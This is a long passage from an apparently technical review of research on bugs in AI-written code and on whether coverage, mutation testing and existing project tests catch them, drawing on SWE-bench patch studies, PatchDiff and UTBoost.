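Tambon and colleagues concluded that most of these patterns are unlike human mistakes. For example, a programmer rarely calls a function that does not exist, and code editors flag such errors. They made an exception for misread requests and missed cases, which resemble human mistakes. Respondents to a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers broadly agreed. They rated missed cases the hardest of the ten patterns to diagnose. One respondent, looking at an example about network addresses, commented, "I would very much forget about IPv6".

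This evidence is limited because the researchers had no collection of human faults to compare with and relied on their own judgement and the respondents'. They also compared a model's first draft with human code as people usually see it, after the programmer has run it and fixed the obvious errors. A person's first draft might also contain plenty of misspelled function names.

The three models are now mostly outdated, but comparing them is still useful. Codex, the strongest, had the smallest share of syntax errors and the largest share of missed cases. If later models continued this trend, their mistakes would look more human and be harder to find. A coding agent can also run its code, so it has a chance to fix crashes before submitting a change.

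### Mistakes that models share with people

Fan and colleagues also studied Codex, but reached a different conclusion from Tambon and colleagues. They compared its faults with the classes in Codeflaws, a collection of faults from human-written competition programs. According to *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Fan and colleagues found that Codex's code shared common mistakes with human-written code, but also had some oddities, such as irrelevant helper functions and names that referred to the wrong algorithm.

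The two conclusions are compatible. Codex's code may contain both missed cases and invented functions, and the overall impression depends on which of them a researcher emphasises and how broad the categories are. Almost any two programmers' mistakes will overlap under a heading as broad as "wrong logic".

Models' mistakes may also overlap with people's, because models learn from human code, including its faults. Jesse and colleagues, cited by Improta and colleagues, showed that code-completion models can reproduce simple bugs confined to a single statement, such as two arguments in the wrong order. Mutation tools insert faults of similar size.

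The updated version of *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) covers 126 studies published up to June 2026. Of these, 83% report faults in what the program does, such as faulty logic or misused variables, 59% report problems with reliability, speed or maintainability, and 48% report syntax errors. Because these figures count studies, a type of fault that many of them report may still be rare.

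Gao and colleagues found that most of the fault categories also occur in human-written code. The main exception is hallucination, in which a model produces something plausible but false, such as a call to a library that does not exist. They treat hallucination as a cause of faults rather than a separate type of fault, because an invented function and a misspelled one can fail in the same way. Few of the studies identified hallucination as the cause of the faults they reported.

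### Coding agents in real projects

A model that writes one function from a docstring is a poor stand-in for an agent that can search a repository and run its tests. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) looked for breaking changes in pull requests to Python projects from agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex (a newer agent with the same name as the older model). Breaking changes can stop other code from working with the program, for instance by renaming a function or removing one of its parameters. The researchers' tool compared the code before and after each change and checked for 17 such patterns.

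The tool found a potential breaking change in 3.45% of the agents' patches and 7.40% of the human ones (a patch here is the change to one file in one commit). The agents did better when they added features or fixed bugs, but worse on other work:

| Type of work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
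| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Some breaking changes are deliberate. A developer may remove an old function when adding a new feature, and the tool could not detect whether anyone still used that function. The human pull requests were also much bigger, averaging about 36 patches compared with the agents' 5, so people may have taken on larger redesigns. The refactoring result raises more concern about agents, because refactoring is supposed to reorganise code without changing what it does.

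A project's own tests will catch a renamed function if they call it by its old name, but they cannot show whether the change broke other projects that use the function, because the suite does not include those projects' code.

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (*Beyond Bug Fixes*, 2026) ran SonarQube on code before and after the merge of each of 1,210 bug-fix pull requests that agents had submitted to Python projects. About 16% of the pull requests introduced at least one new issue, usually one that makes code harder to maintain, such as repeated text or excessive complexity. SonarQube labelled only 48 of the new issues "bugs".

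The most common of these, with 23 cases, was a call with the wrong number of arguments. In Python such a call normally crashes as soon as it runs, yet the projects merged these changes, so no test ran those lines unless the warnings were wrong or a project ignored a failing test. Measuring test coverage would have revealed that gap, whoever wrote the code. Sixteen of the 23 cases came from Claude Code, which accounted for only 15 of the pull requests, so a few changes may explain most of the total. The study had no human pull requests for comparison.

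Ji and colleagues instead started with bugs that people had labelled in real projects, and used a detector of model-written code to estimate how many came from models. The detector classified 10.79% of the bugs from the US National Vulnerability Database as model-written, and 5.56% of those from OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for crashes by feeding programs unusual inputs. But the detector relies on how predictable the code is, and the researchers had no confirmed authorship to check its results against. Even if the percentages were accurate, we would need to know how much of the projects' code models wrote to tell whether they are more prone to bugs. Models that wrote 10% of the bugs would be worse than average if they wrote 5% of the code, but better than average if they wrote 20%.

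With records of which commits came from an AI tool, researchers don't have to guess whether AI wrote the code. Improta and colleagues cite a large study of such commits, which often introduced faults, security issues and code that was hard to maintain. Developers never fixed a substantial share of these problems. Some may have been too minor to fix, so tests did not necessarily miss the problems that remained.

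### What a test needs to catch the fault

None of these studies compares how often the same tests catch human-written and model-written faults. But Tambon and colleagues print several of the faulty functions, so readers can work out which inputs would expose those faults.

| What the model's function did | A test that passes | A test that can expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Called an invented function on each file path in a list | An empty list | Any list with a path in it |
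| Converted a number to text by using it as a position in the alphabet supplied | A positive number smaller than the size of the alphabet | A larger number |
| Listed the corners of a polygon correctly only for the four-cornered example in the docstring | The example in the docstring | A polygon with three or five corners |
| Sorted a program's command-line options, which nobody had requested | Options already in alphabetical order | Options in any other order |
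| Checked whether a network address was the local machine, but only against three standard addresses | Any of the three | The machine's own name |

Almost any test catches the invented function, because the program crashes when it reaches the call. In Java or C, the program normally wouldn't build. The second function also crashes on a larger number. An agent that runs its code on a few realistic inputs would probably notice both faults and fix them.

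A test still catches a crash only if it includes an input that triggers it. Gao and colleagues describe a function written by GPT-3.5 that should report whether the keys in a table are all lower case or all upper case. It works on ordinary text but crashes if it reaches a key that is a number. A programmer who overlooked numeric keys when writing the function may well overlook them again when writing the tests.

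The other faults can produce a wrong answer without a crash. Given five corners, the polygon function returns four groups of corners instead of five. The address check identifies the machine's own name as another machine's. This check is a single statement, so one test gives full coverage even if it never tries that name. Whether a test catches the sorted-options fault also depends on the oracle. A test that uses options in another order triggers the fault but still passes if its assertion checks only that every option is present.

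These quiet faults include missed cases, one of the two patterns that Tambon and colleagues thought were most like human mistakes. The other pattern is misread requests. These can cause a crash, as in the number-to-text function, but the researchers associate both patterns with failed assertions, where the code runs but gives a wrong answer. The patterns that look strangest in a model's code, such as invented functions and broken syntax, are mostly the easiest for a test to catch. A test suite could therefore catch nearly all the unfamiliar faults while continuing to miss the familiar ones.

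Security weaknesses do not fit this pattern. A function open to command injection can behave correctly on every normal input and fail only when a test supplies text that contains a command. A race condition may appear only when two operations happen at the wrong moment. Improta and colleagues cite CWEval, a benchmark that tests both function and security, where code that passed the functional tests could still fail the security tests. Claude Opus 4.8's code drew more warnings for command injection and race conditions than people's code did. If those warnings reflect real weaknesses, a suite that tests only normal use would miss more of them in the model's code than in people's, even if it caught ordinary faults equally well in both.

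## Do coverage and mutation scores show whether model-written faults will be caught?

A team that raises its coverage or mutation score expects its tests to catch more faults. Researchers have tested this expectation on human-written faults since the 1990s and still disagree about how far it holds. A poor result for model-written faults therefore means little unless it is compared with the results for human-written ones.

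### Mutants and human-written faults

Just and colleagues found that 73% of real faults were coupled to mutants by comparing two versions of the project's test suite for each fault. The first version passed on the faulty program, and the second added the one test with which developers had exposed the fault. If mutants can stand in for the fault, the added test should also kill a mutant that the other tests missed.

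The researchers made 480 such pairs. The extra test raised the mutation score in 75% of them but raised statement coverage in only 46%. In the other 54%, the test exposed a real fault without running any new statements, so a coverage report would not have shown that the suite needed it. The mutation score still rose in 59% of those pairs, though usually because the test killed only one to three extra mutants.

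The remaining 95 of the 357 faults had no coupled mutant. A stronger or additional mutation operator would have helped with 32 of them. One program, for instance, halved a whole number using integer division, which drops the fraction, and the tool had no operator that made that type of change. The other 63 faults, more than a sixth of the total, had no obvious matching operator. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and developers had to rework it. Seven were extra code that developers had to delete. Another program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them, which fails when the product of two nonzero numbers falls outside the computer's range and comes out as zero.

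These exceptions are a reason to worry about model-written code. Tambon and colleagues found that models often misread the request and sometimes added things nobody had requested. Such faults seem closer to a wrong algorithm or surplus code than to a swapped comparison operator.

But the look of a fault is a poor guide to whether a mutant can represent it. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) compared artificial faults with the real ones in a later version of Defects4J, Just and colleagues' collection. PIT's simple mutants matched 65% of the real faults, where a match meant that exactly the same tests failed on both. A tool trained on developers' bug fixes to produce realistic-looking faults matched only 10%, although it also made far fewer mutants. In one example, a developer had forgotten to check for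 a missing value, while PIT kept the check but replaced its condition with "true". The two programs look different but behave identically. A simple mutant could likewise behave the same as a model's odd-looking mistake.

### Do higher scores mean better suites?

Coupling concerns one fault and the tests that expose it, but a team looking at a score of 80% wants to know whether its suite will catch more faults than one with 60%. Just and colleagues tested this with 35,141 automatically generated test suites. Suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect a real fault, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. In four of the five programs, it was stronger than the correlation for statement coverage.

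Some of this may be an effect of suite size. A suite with more tests usually runs more code, kills more mutants and detects more faults, even if the tests are poorly chosen. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tried to remove this effect by comparing suites with the same number of tests. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests for five large Java programs, with 1,000 suites at each size. They ranked the suites by coverage and by the mutants they killed, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

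When the researchers ignored size, the agreement was between 0.79 and 0.95. At a fixed size it always fell. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size. The researchers concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but is a bad target. Since they used mutants in place of real faults, their result applies to real faults only as far as mutants represent them.

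*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) applied the same method to mutation scores, using 231 real faults in Java programs and 68 in C. The correlation between a suite's mutation score and whether it detected the fault was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when suites varied in size, but about 0.05 to 0.20 when size was fixed.

Yet among suites of equal size, the top tenth by mutation score detected more faults than suites in general. Where the gain was statistically significant, it averaged 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. It was not significant for 93 of the Java faults and 9 of the C faults. The researchers also explain how mutants can be useful when the overall score predicts so little. For half of the faults, at least one mutant behaved almost exactly like the fault, but fewer than 1% of the mutants did this. The score also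 counts all the other mutants, most of which have nothing to do with the fault in question.

### The argument about suite size

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that holding suite size constant was a mistake. Just and Holmes were both on the team, and one of them had used that method in his own earlier work. Developers write a test because they have added a feature, found a bug or noticed a gap in coverage, not to fill a quota of 30 randomly chosen tests. Comparing random suites of 30 tests therefore shows little about the suites people write.

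There is also a statistical problem. Suppose that a pool contains *N* tests, of which *K* detect a certain fault, and that a researcher draws *n* of them at random. With C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*,

*p = chance that the suite detects the fault = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)*

A suite either detects the fault or does not, while a mutation score can take many values. A yes-or-no result cannot follow a smoothly varying score perfectly, so the correlation has a ceiling below 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the ceiling is

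*highest possible correlation = φ(z) ÷ √(p × (1 − p))*

where *z* is the point on the standard normal curve that has a share *p* of the area to one side, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve there. The ceiling is 0.80 when half of the suites detect the fault and 0.58 when 90% do.

For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool detected the fault. A suite made of a random tenth of the pool detects it 91% of the time, which limits the correlation between score and detection to at most 0.56. Larger suites almost always detect it, so there are few misses to predict and the correlation shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues found that for 11 of the 20 suite sizes in Papadakis and colleagues' experiment, most faults had detection rates this extreme, either below 10% or above 90%.

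This weakens the evidence that mutation scores are a poor guide to real faults. It weakens Inozemtseva and Holmes's finding less, because they compared two percentages and so did not face this ceiling, although their suites were just as artificial. For human-written faults, the results suggest that most have a mutant that behaves like them, that suites with very high mutation scores are better than competing suites, and that a modest difference in coverage or mutation score is weak evidence that one suite is better.

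### How Hamidi and colleagues collected model-written faults

Hamidi, Papadakis and colleagues ran the main experiment on model-written faults. They used five small or mid-range models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The tasks came from four sets of Python programming problems. HumanEval+ and MBPP contain short exercises, BigCodeBench tasks use many software libraries, and NaturalCodeBench tasks are modelled on users' real requests.

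Each model attempted every task 20 times, ten with the original description and ten with a version that Larbi and colleagues had deliberately made worse in earlier work, for example by leaving something out. A model then wrote extra tests to look for differences in behavior between each program and the task's reference solution. A program counted as faulty if its behavior differed in any of these tests.

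| Stage | Programs |
|---|---|
| Written by the five models | 233,300 |
| Behaved differently from the reference solution | 73,785 |
| Left after removing 43,272 "trivial" faults | 30,513 |
| Hardest fault for each task and model | 6,066 |

The researchers defined a fault's difficulty as the share of tests that do not trigger it. About 16% of the faulty programs failed more than 99% of the tests. The researchers removed every fault that more than a quarter of the tests triggered, although the paper describes the "trivial" faults it removed as ones that almost any test can reveal. They then kept only the hardest remaining fault for each combination of task and model, which left 8% of the faulty programs.

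This selection is sensible because finding a program that always crashes doesn't require a sophisticated measure. But it also means that the detection rates below describe the hardest faults and don't measure how many model-written faults tests catch overall.

Next, a model wrote a pool of tests for each faulty program, about ten on average. To build a suite for one criterion, such as branch coverage, the researchers picked tests at random and kept each one that raised the score, until the suite scored as high as the whole pool. They built 100 such suites for each pair of fault and criterion. If a criterion is a good guide to faults, the smaller suites should trigger nearly all the faults that the full pools trigger.

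### Triggering was moderate and detection was close to zero

On average, suites built for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those for branch coverage 38.9%, and those for mutation score 32.2%. The next table shows the share of faults triggered on each problem set, averaged over the five models.

| Problems | Faults | Whole pool | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
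|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 520 | 32% | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| MBPP | 1,530 | 38% | 34% | 50% | 27% |
| BigCodeBench | 3,925 | 62% | 40% | 44% | 47% |
| NaturalCodeBench | 91 | 53% | 42% | 44% | 39% |

The paper's abstract reports that mutation testing did marginally better than coverage at both triggering and detecting faults. The averages do not support this for triggering. Part of the difference comes from weighting, since the averages count NaturalCodeBench's 91 faults as much as BigCodeBench's 3,925. If every fault counts equally, mutation score beats statement coverage (about 40% to 37%) but still trails branch coverage (about 44%). The claim in the results section is more cautious than the abstract's, with no consistent winner.

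One MBPP figure in the table cannot be right as it stands. The suites built for branch coverage triggered 50% of the faults, but the full pool of tests they were drawn from triggered only 38%, and a selection of tests cannot trigger a fault that the full pool misses. Hamidi and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, and branch coverage would lose much of its lead without the discrepancy.

The share of faults triggered depended far more on the model than on the criterion. On BigCodeBench, suites built for branch coverage triggered 81% of GPT-5 mini's faults and 23% of Llama's. For any one model, the shares for the three criteria were usually within about 15 percentage points of each other.

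Detection rates were much lower than triggering rates, at 1% to 2% for all three criteria. Even the full pools detected only 3% to 8% of the faults, depending on the set of problems. The tests often reached the fault and made the program return a wrong answer, but their assertions still passed. The model had written the tests from the faulty program, and models tend to write assertions that match what the given code does.

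The researchers tried to repair the assertions in tests that triggered a fault. They removed the expected results and asked a model to supply new ones from the task description, without showing it the faulty code. For the mutation suites, this raised average detection by about 6.6 percentage points, from just under 2% to between 8% and 9%. The best case was GPT-5 mini on BigCodeBench, where detection rose from 1% to 28.6%.

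Detection did not change for the coverage suites. Hamidi and colleagues say they expected this because only the assertions were new and the tests still ran the same code. But that was also true of the mutation suites, and detection depends on the assertions. The 6.6 points may therefore be due as much to how the researchers applied the new assertions as to any advantage of mutation analysis.

### Do mutants fail to couple with model-written faults?

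Hamidi and colleagues claim in their paper's introduction that mutants do not couple with model-written faults, contrasting the results with those of Ojdanic and colleagues. This claim is the main argument that agents' code needs new measures of test quality, so the evidence for it matters.

No measurement of coupling shows whether tests will catch model-written faults. Just and colleagues checked whether the test that exposed each fault also killed a new mutant. Ojdanic and colleagues checked whether the same tests failed on a mutant and on the fault. The experiment on model-written faults includes neither check. The claim rests on the low triggering and detection rates, both of which have other explanations.

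The detection rate depends mostly on the assertions. A suite could kill every mutant that behaves like the fault and still accept the fault itself, if its assertions define the faulty output as correct. Detection would then be near zero even if the mutants were perfectly coupled to the faults.

The triggering rate depends heavily on how the researchers chose the faults. If one test in ten triggers a fault, three tests picked at random have a 27% chance of including one that triggers it (1 − 0.9³), and five have a 41% chance. A sample of small suites and hard-to-trigger faults will therefore produce rates between 30% and 40%, whether people or models wrote the code.

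However, faults that are hard to detect can still be coupled to mutants. Each human-written fault had slipped past a large test suite until a developer wrote a test that exposed it, and in most cases only one test in the project's whole suite exposed the fault. Most of these faults were still coupled to mutants. Measuring coupling directly might show that hard model-written faults are less coupled than hard human-written ones, but a triggering rate can't show this.

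Two comparisons within the experiment are more informative because they hold the faults constant. The first compares a mutation suite with the pool of tests it came from. On BigCodeBench, the suites matched the pool's mutation score but triggered only 47% of the faults, compared with 62% for the pool. Some tests in the pool evidently exposed further faults without killing further mutants. This is a weakness of the mutation score, but it also appears with human-written faults. In a quarter of Just and colleagues' pairs, the test that exposed the fault killed no new mutant.

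As the suites grew, choosing tests by coverage or mutation score triggered few more faults than choosing them at random. But each program had only about ten tests, which leaves any selection method little room to do better. Papadakis and colleagues had also already found that, at fixed suite sizes, mutation score correlates only weakly with detection of human-written faults, so a similar result for model-written faults is hard to attribute to their having been written by models.

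The experiment has no control group of human-written faults. A fair test would collect wrong solutions to the same tasks from people and from models, match them for difficulty, run the same tests on both, and count how many faults in each group have a coupled mutant. Without that comparison, the results could mean that models make a different kind of mistake, but they fit equally well with the view that some faults are hard to catch whoever wrote them.

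If one of the worsened task descriptions leaves out a rule, a program can meet the description and still differ from the reference solution, which the experiment counts as a fault. Tests derived from the code cannot be expected to find such a fault, just as tests derived from the shop's function would not reveal the missing discount.

The setting also differs from a coding agent's work. The models wrote single functions without running them, and none was among the strongest available. An agent that runs its code would probably remove many of the trivial faults, so concentrating on the hard ones may bring the experiment closer to practice. It is unknown whether stronger models leave the same sort of hard faults.

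### Model-written tests on human-written faults

The near-zero detection rates could be due to the code or the tests, since models wrote both. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) help separate these explanations by using model-written tests with human-made faults.

The researchers took 318 methods (functions belonging to a class) from Defects4J, each with a faulty version and the developers' fixed version. Eleven models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, wrote a test suite for each version of each method. Some models did this both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so there were 13 configurations, which produced 101,123 tests. A suite counted as detecting the fault if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one.

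When the models were given the fixed version, the scores were useful for comparing models. Models whose suites had higher average branch coverage also detected more of the real faults, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was also 0.86 for mutation score, and 0.62 for statement coverage. Limiting every suite to the same number of tests barely changed the correlation for branch coverage, except in the smallest suites, which had three tests, where it fell to 0.68. Zhao and colleagues suggest that size mattered less than in the older studies because a model writes as many tests as a method seems to need, whereas the older suites were random samples of a project's tests.

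The scores were much weaker predictors of detection among suites from the same model, where correlations between coverage and detection were typically below 0.2 and those for mutation score were also weak. A high score may therefore indicate a capable model, which tends to choose better inputs and write better assertions, without showing which of its suites are good. The comparison between models also uses only 13 data points, some of which are the same model in two modes.

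When the models saw the faulty version, the correlation between coverage and detection was weak everywhere, even between models. The shop's function shows why. Suppose a model writes tests from the version with the mistyped `>` and records the fees that the function returns:

| Order | Fee the test expects | Correct fee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | **5** | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

All three tests pass, with 100% statement and branch coverage. The mutation score is also 100%, but only because the test at 50 kills the mutant that changes `>` to `>=`, and that change corrects the program.

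Zhao and colleagues found the same thing in a real fault from the Apache Commons Lang library. A method was supposed to report whether two pieces of text had the same contents, but it returned "false" if Java stored them in different types of object. Given the fixed method, a model wrote a test that required "true" for two copies of "abc" stored in different types. Given the faulty method, it wrote almost the same test, with the same inputs, but required "false".

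A higher score is good news when the code is correct, because the tests record more behaviour that a later mistake might disturb. But when the code is already faulty, an additional test may record the fault as expected behaviour. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for the faulty versions, because mutation analysis requires every test to pass on the original program and so has to exclude any test that exposes the fault. A team can therefore get a perfect mutation score on faulty code only with tests that miss the fault.

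When an agent writes a function and its tests together, nobody has yet established that the function is correct, and the score cannot show that it is. Once a person has confirmed the behaviour, the same tests and score become useful for protecting the function against later changes, including changes by other agents.

Human-written faults also led the models to write tests that missed them, so at least part of the failure to detect model-written faults comes from how the tests were written. How much comes from the faults themselves is unclear, because the two experiments differ in programming language, program size and how the researchers selected the faults.

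### Who wrote the fault and who wrote the tests

The table sorts the studies of real faults by who wrote the faults and who wrote the tests. It leaves out Inozemtseva and Holmes because they used only mutants. The studies in the top left cell added tests from older automatic tools to the developers' tests.

| | Tests by people | Tests by models |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-written faults** | Just and colleagues: 73% of faults coupled to mutants. Papadakis and colleagues: weak correlation at a fixed suite size, but better detection at the highest mutation scores. | Zhao and colleagues: the scores help to compare models if the code they saw was correct. Coverage is uninformative if it was faulty. |
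| **Model-written faults** | None of these studies. | Hamidi and colleagues: 32% to 39% of hard faults triggered and 1% to 2% detected, with little difference between criteria. |

The empty cell is for an agent working in an established project, where developers wrote the tests long before the agent changed the code. The developers cannot have copied the expected results from the agent's mistake, but their tests have the opposite weakness, because the developers wrote them without knowing what the agent would be asked to do.

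## How well existing project tests check agents' changes

When a coding agent changes an established project, the change first has to pass tests that developers wrote for earlier versions of the code. These tests can miss a fault if they never run the changed lines, or if they run them but still pass when the result is wrong.

### Do the tests run the changed lines?

A project's overall coverage says little about any one change. If tests run 9,000 of a program's 10,000 lines and an agent adds 20 lines that no test runs, coverage slips from 90% to 89.8%. In a study of 47 projects from before coding agents, Hilton and colleagues found no correlation between overall coverage and the coverage of individual patches, according to *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023). Researchers therefore also measure diff coverage, which counts only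 the lines that a change adds, including the new versions of edited lines:

*diff coverage = added executable lines that the tests run ÷ all added executable lines*

Diff coverage of the 20 new lines is 0%. The formula ignores deletions, so if an agent only removes a safety check, the change has no diff coverage value.

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, collected 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. They measured coverage for 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones, from the 44 projects they could build and run. If the agent had also changed tests, they undid those changes first so that only the project's existing tests counted.

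The existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. They ran every changed line in about a third of the Java requests. In 64.8% of the Python requests, they ran none of the changed lines, so a passing result gave no information about whether the new code worked.

Existing tests miss some new code partly because nobody has written tests for features that don't exist yet. Dipongkor and colleagues break the figures down by type of work for the requests that included test changes. Before those changes, the existing tests ran 74.8% of the new lines in Java bug fixes but 39.7% in Java features. In Python, the figures were 36.4% and 18.3%. The difference between the languages may be due to the kinds of project sampled, since the Python requests included more feature work and the typical Python project was about 3 years old, compared with 11 for Java.

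The tests covered error-handling code least. The table shows the share of added lines that no test ran, including the agents' own tests.

| Kind of line | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 16.1% of 671 | 63.1% of 9,472 |
| "If" conditions | 13.3% of 308 | 62.5% of 3,094 |
| Lines that raise an error | 67.5% of 80 | 82.3% of 536 |
| Lines in blocks that catch errors | 86.0% of 43 | 81.0% of 1,356 |

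The last Java figure comes from only 43 lines, but the Python figures show the same weakness in a much larger sample. To run such a line, a test usually has to deliberately create a problem, such as a lost connection or a corrupt file.

These figures would suggest a problem specific to agents if tests ran most of the lines that people change, but Dipongkor and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed signs of agent involvement with 95,759 that did not, all from 391 Java projects. They compared the two groups within each project and adjusted for the size of the change. In the 95 projects that they could build, they detected no difference in how well tests covered the changes to production code.

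That comparison includes the tests that came with each pull request, so it does not measure the existing tests alone. Some of the "human" requests may also contain agent work that left no trace. Poorly tested patches are an old problem. Milanese and colleagues cite Bailey and Cadar, who followed nine mature projects over a decade and found that many patches remained poorly tested even as overall coverage rose. So for Java, there is little sign that agents' changes go untested more often than people's do. The comparison does not cover Python, where the existing tests ran far fewer of the agents' lines.

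### How SWE-bench decides that a patch passes

Most of the evidence on whether tests accept wrong code comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks taken from the history of 12 Python projects. Each task is an issue that developers have resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests that will check it. Many researchers use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after paying 93 developers to screen out unfair ones.

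SWE-bench requires an agent's patch to pass two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, so they check whether the agent resolved the issue. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the reference patch, so they check whether the agent broke anything. But Wang and colleagues, who studied whether "solved" tasks were really solved, point out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers edited for the original fix, not the rest of the project's suite.

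The rule is therefore weaker than an ordinary project's automatic checks, which would normally run the whole suite, but stronger in that it includes fail-to-pass tests. A project would seldom have those for a new issue, because developers usually write them along with the fix. An agent's patch to a live project may be checked only by the older tests, which passed while the bug was still there.

### Running the rest of the suite

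Wang and colleagues examined 877 plausible patches to SWE-bench Verified tasks, written by the agents CodeStory, Learn-by-Interact and OpenHands. They first ran all the developers' test files. After excluding tests with unstable results and failures that concerned only coding style, they found that on average 7.8% of the patches failed at least one test that the reference patch passed.

One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor. The new encoding did not work with Django's existing function for decoding the older format. A developer had written a test that exposed the mismatch, but SWE-bench did not run the file containing it.

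These failures are good news about the projects' tests, which caught the mistakes as soon as somebody ran them. To look for wrong patches that the whole suite would miss, the researchers built a tool called PatchDiff, which searches for inputs on which the agent's patch and the reference patch behave differently. It works as follows:

1. PatchDiff finds the functions that either patch modifies and runs the project's tests to record how they reach those functions. The first function that a test calls on the way becomes a target. PatchDiff keeps up to ten targets, preferring those with the fewest calls in between.
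2. It gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, the two patches and the code around a target, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. The model makes ten attempts per target and gets two chances to repair tests that fail with both patches.
3. PatchDiff runs each promising test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

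A difference does not show which patch is right, so the researchers then inspected a sample by hand.

The main example comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. `Point2D` creates a point in the plane and is supposed to reject imaginary coordinates. A user reported that it also rejected the point (1, 2) when SymPy's automatic evaluation was off. The check took the imaginary part of each coordinate and rejected the point if any result was not zero. With evaluation off, SymPy returned an unevaluated expression instead of the number zero, so the check rejected every point.

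The developers' patch checks explicitly whether the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. Both patches accept (1, 2), so both pass SWE-bench's tests. PatchDiff produced a test that tries to create a point with the imaginary number *i* as a coordinate while evaluation is off. The developers' version raises an error, as it should, but CodeStory's version creates the point.

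GenProg did something very similar to libtiff a decade earlier, when it removed a faulty overflow check instead of correcting it. Coverage would not have exposed CodeStory's mistake, because tests can cover both outcomes of the "if" it added without ever trying an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off. Any test that creates an ordinary point covers one outcome, and the test for the reported bug covers the other.

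### How many of the passing patches were wrong?

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Most of those 260 had passed every test the developers had written. Wang and colleagues sampled 77 and judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not tell whether the other 51 were correct.

Half of the 22 wrong patches broke something unrelated to the issue, as in SymPy. Six fixed the issue for some valid inputs but not for others. Three made an unnecessary, harmful change, such as a repeated line that put duplicate entries in a list. The last two contained plain coding errors. One of them tried to catch a type of error that the file never defined, and no test ran that branch.

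Across the whole sample, the behaviour differed much more often because the agent had changed something extra (27.3%) than because it had left out part of the developers' change (5.2%). However, all these patches had already passed the fail-to-pass tests, which would have rejected many of the patches that left something out. Omissions like the shop function that ignores the discount could therefore be much more common in a project without such tests.

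The paper estimates that 11.0% of the 877 plausible patches are wrong. The sample covered 30% of the patches that PatchDiff had flagged and included 22 wrong ones, which suggests about 73 in total. Another 23 patches that PatchDiff had not flagged failed the developers' full suite, bringing the number of wrong patches to about 96. The three agents attempted 1,500 tasks between them, so 96 false successes raise their average score by 6.4 percentage points. The abstract gives 6.2 points, but the body of the paper gives 6.4, which matches the arithmetic.

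The estimate is rough, since sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 8% to 14%. The estimate also counts all 51 undecided patches as acceptable. If they were all wrong, the figure would be about 30%. Another project, SWE-ABS, put the share of accepted patches that are wrong at one in five.

Eleven of the 22 wrong patches had passed all the developers' tests. Scaled up, that means about 37 of the 809 patches that passed the full suite were wrong, or 4.5%. This rate is more useful for a team that runs its full suite. It counts only patches that were certainly wrong, and the suite included tests written for the issue the agent was fixing.

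### Cases that nobody thought to test

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also added tests to SWE-bench, and its main example is an ordinary missed case. One task was to make a function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data when fitting a curve to *x* and *y* values. One agent's patch removed missing values from *x* and *y* separately, then raised an error if the two lengths differed. The patch passed the developers' test, which had missing values in both *x* and *y*, but failed when Yu and colleagues tried data with a missing value only in *x*.

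The tool UTBoost used GPT-4o to choose where new tests belonged and write them, based on the issue, the code and the developers' tests. When the reference patch and an agent's patch gave different results on the new tests, two of the UTBoost researchers decided whether the original tests were inadequate. They found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and the new tests showed that 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. That percentage applies only to the 26 tasks with inadequate tests, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

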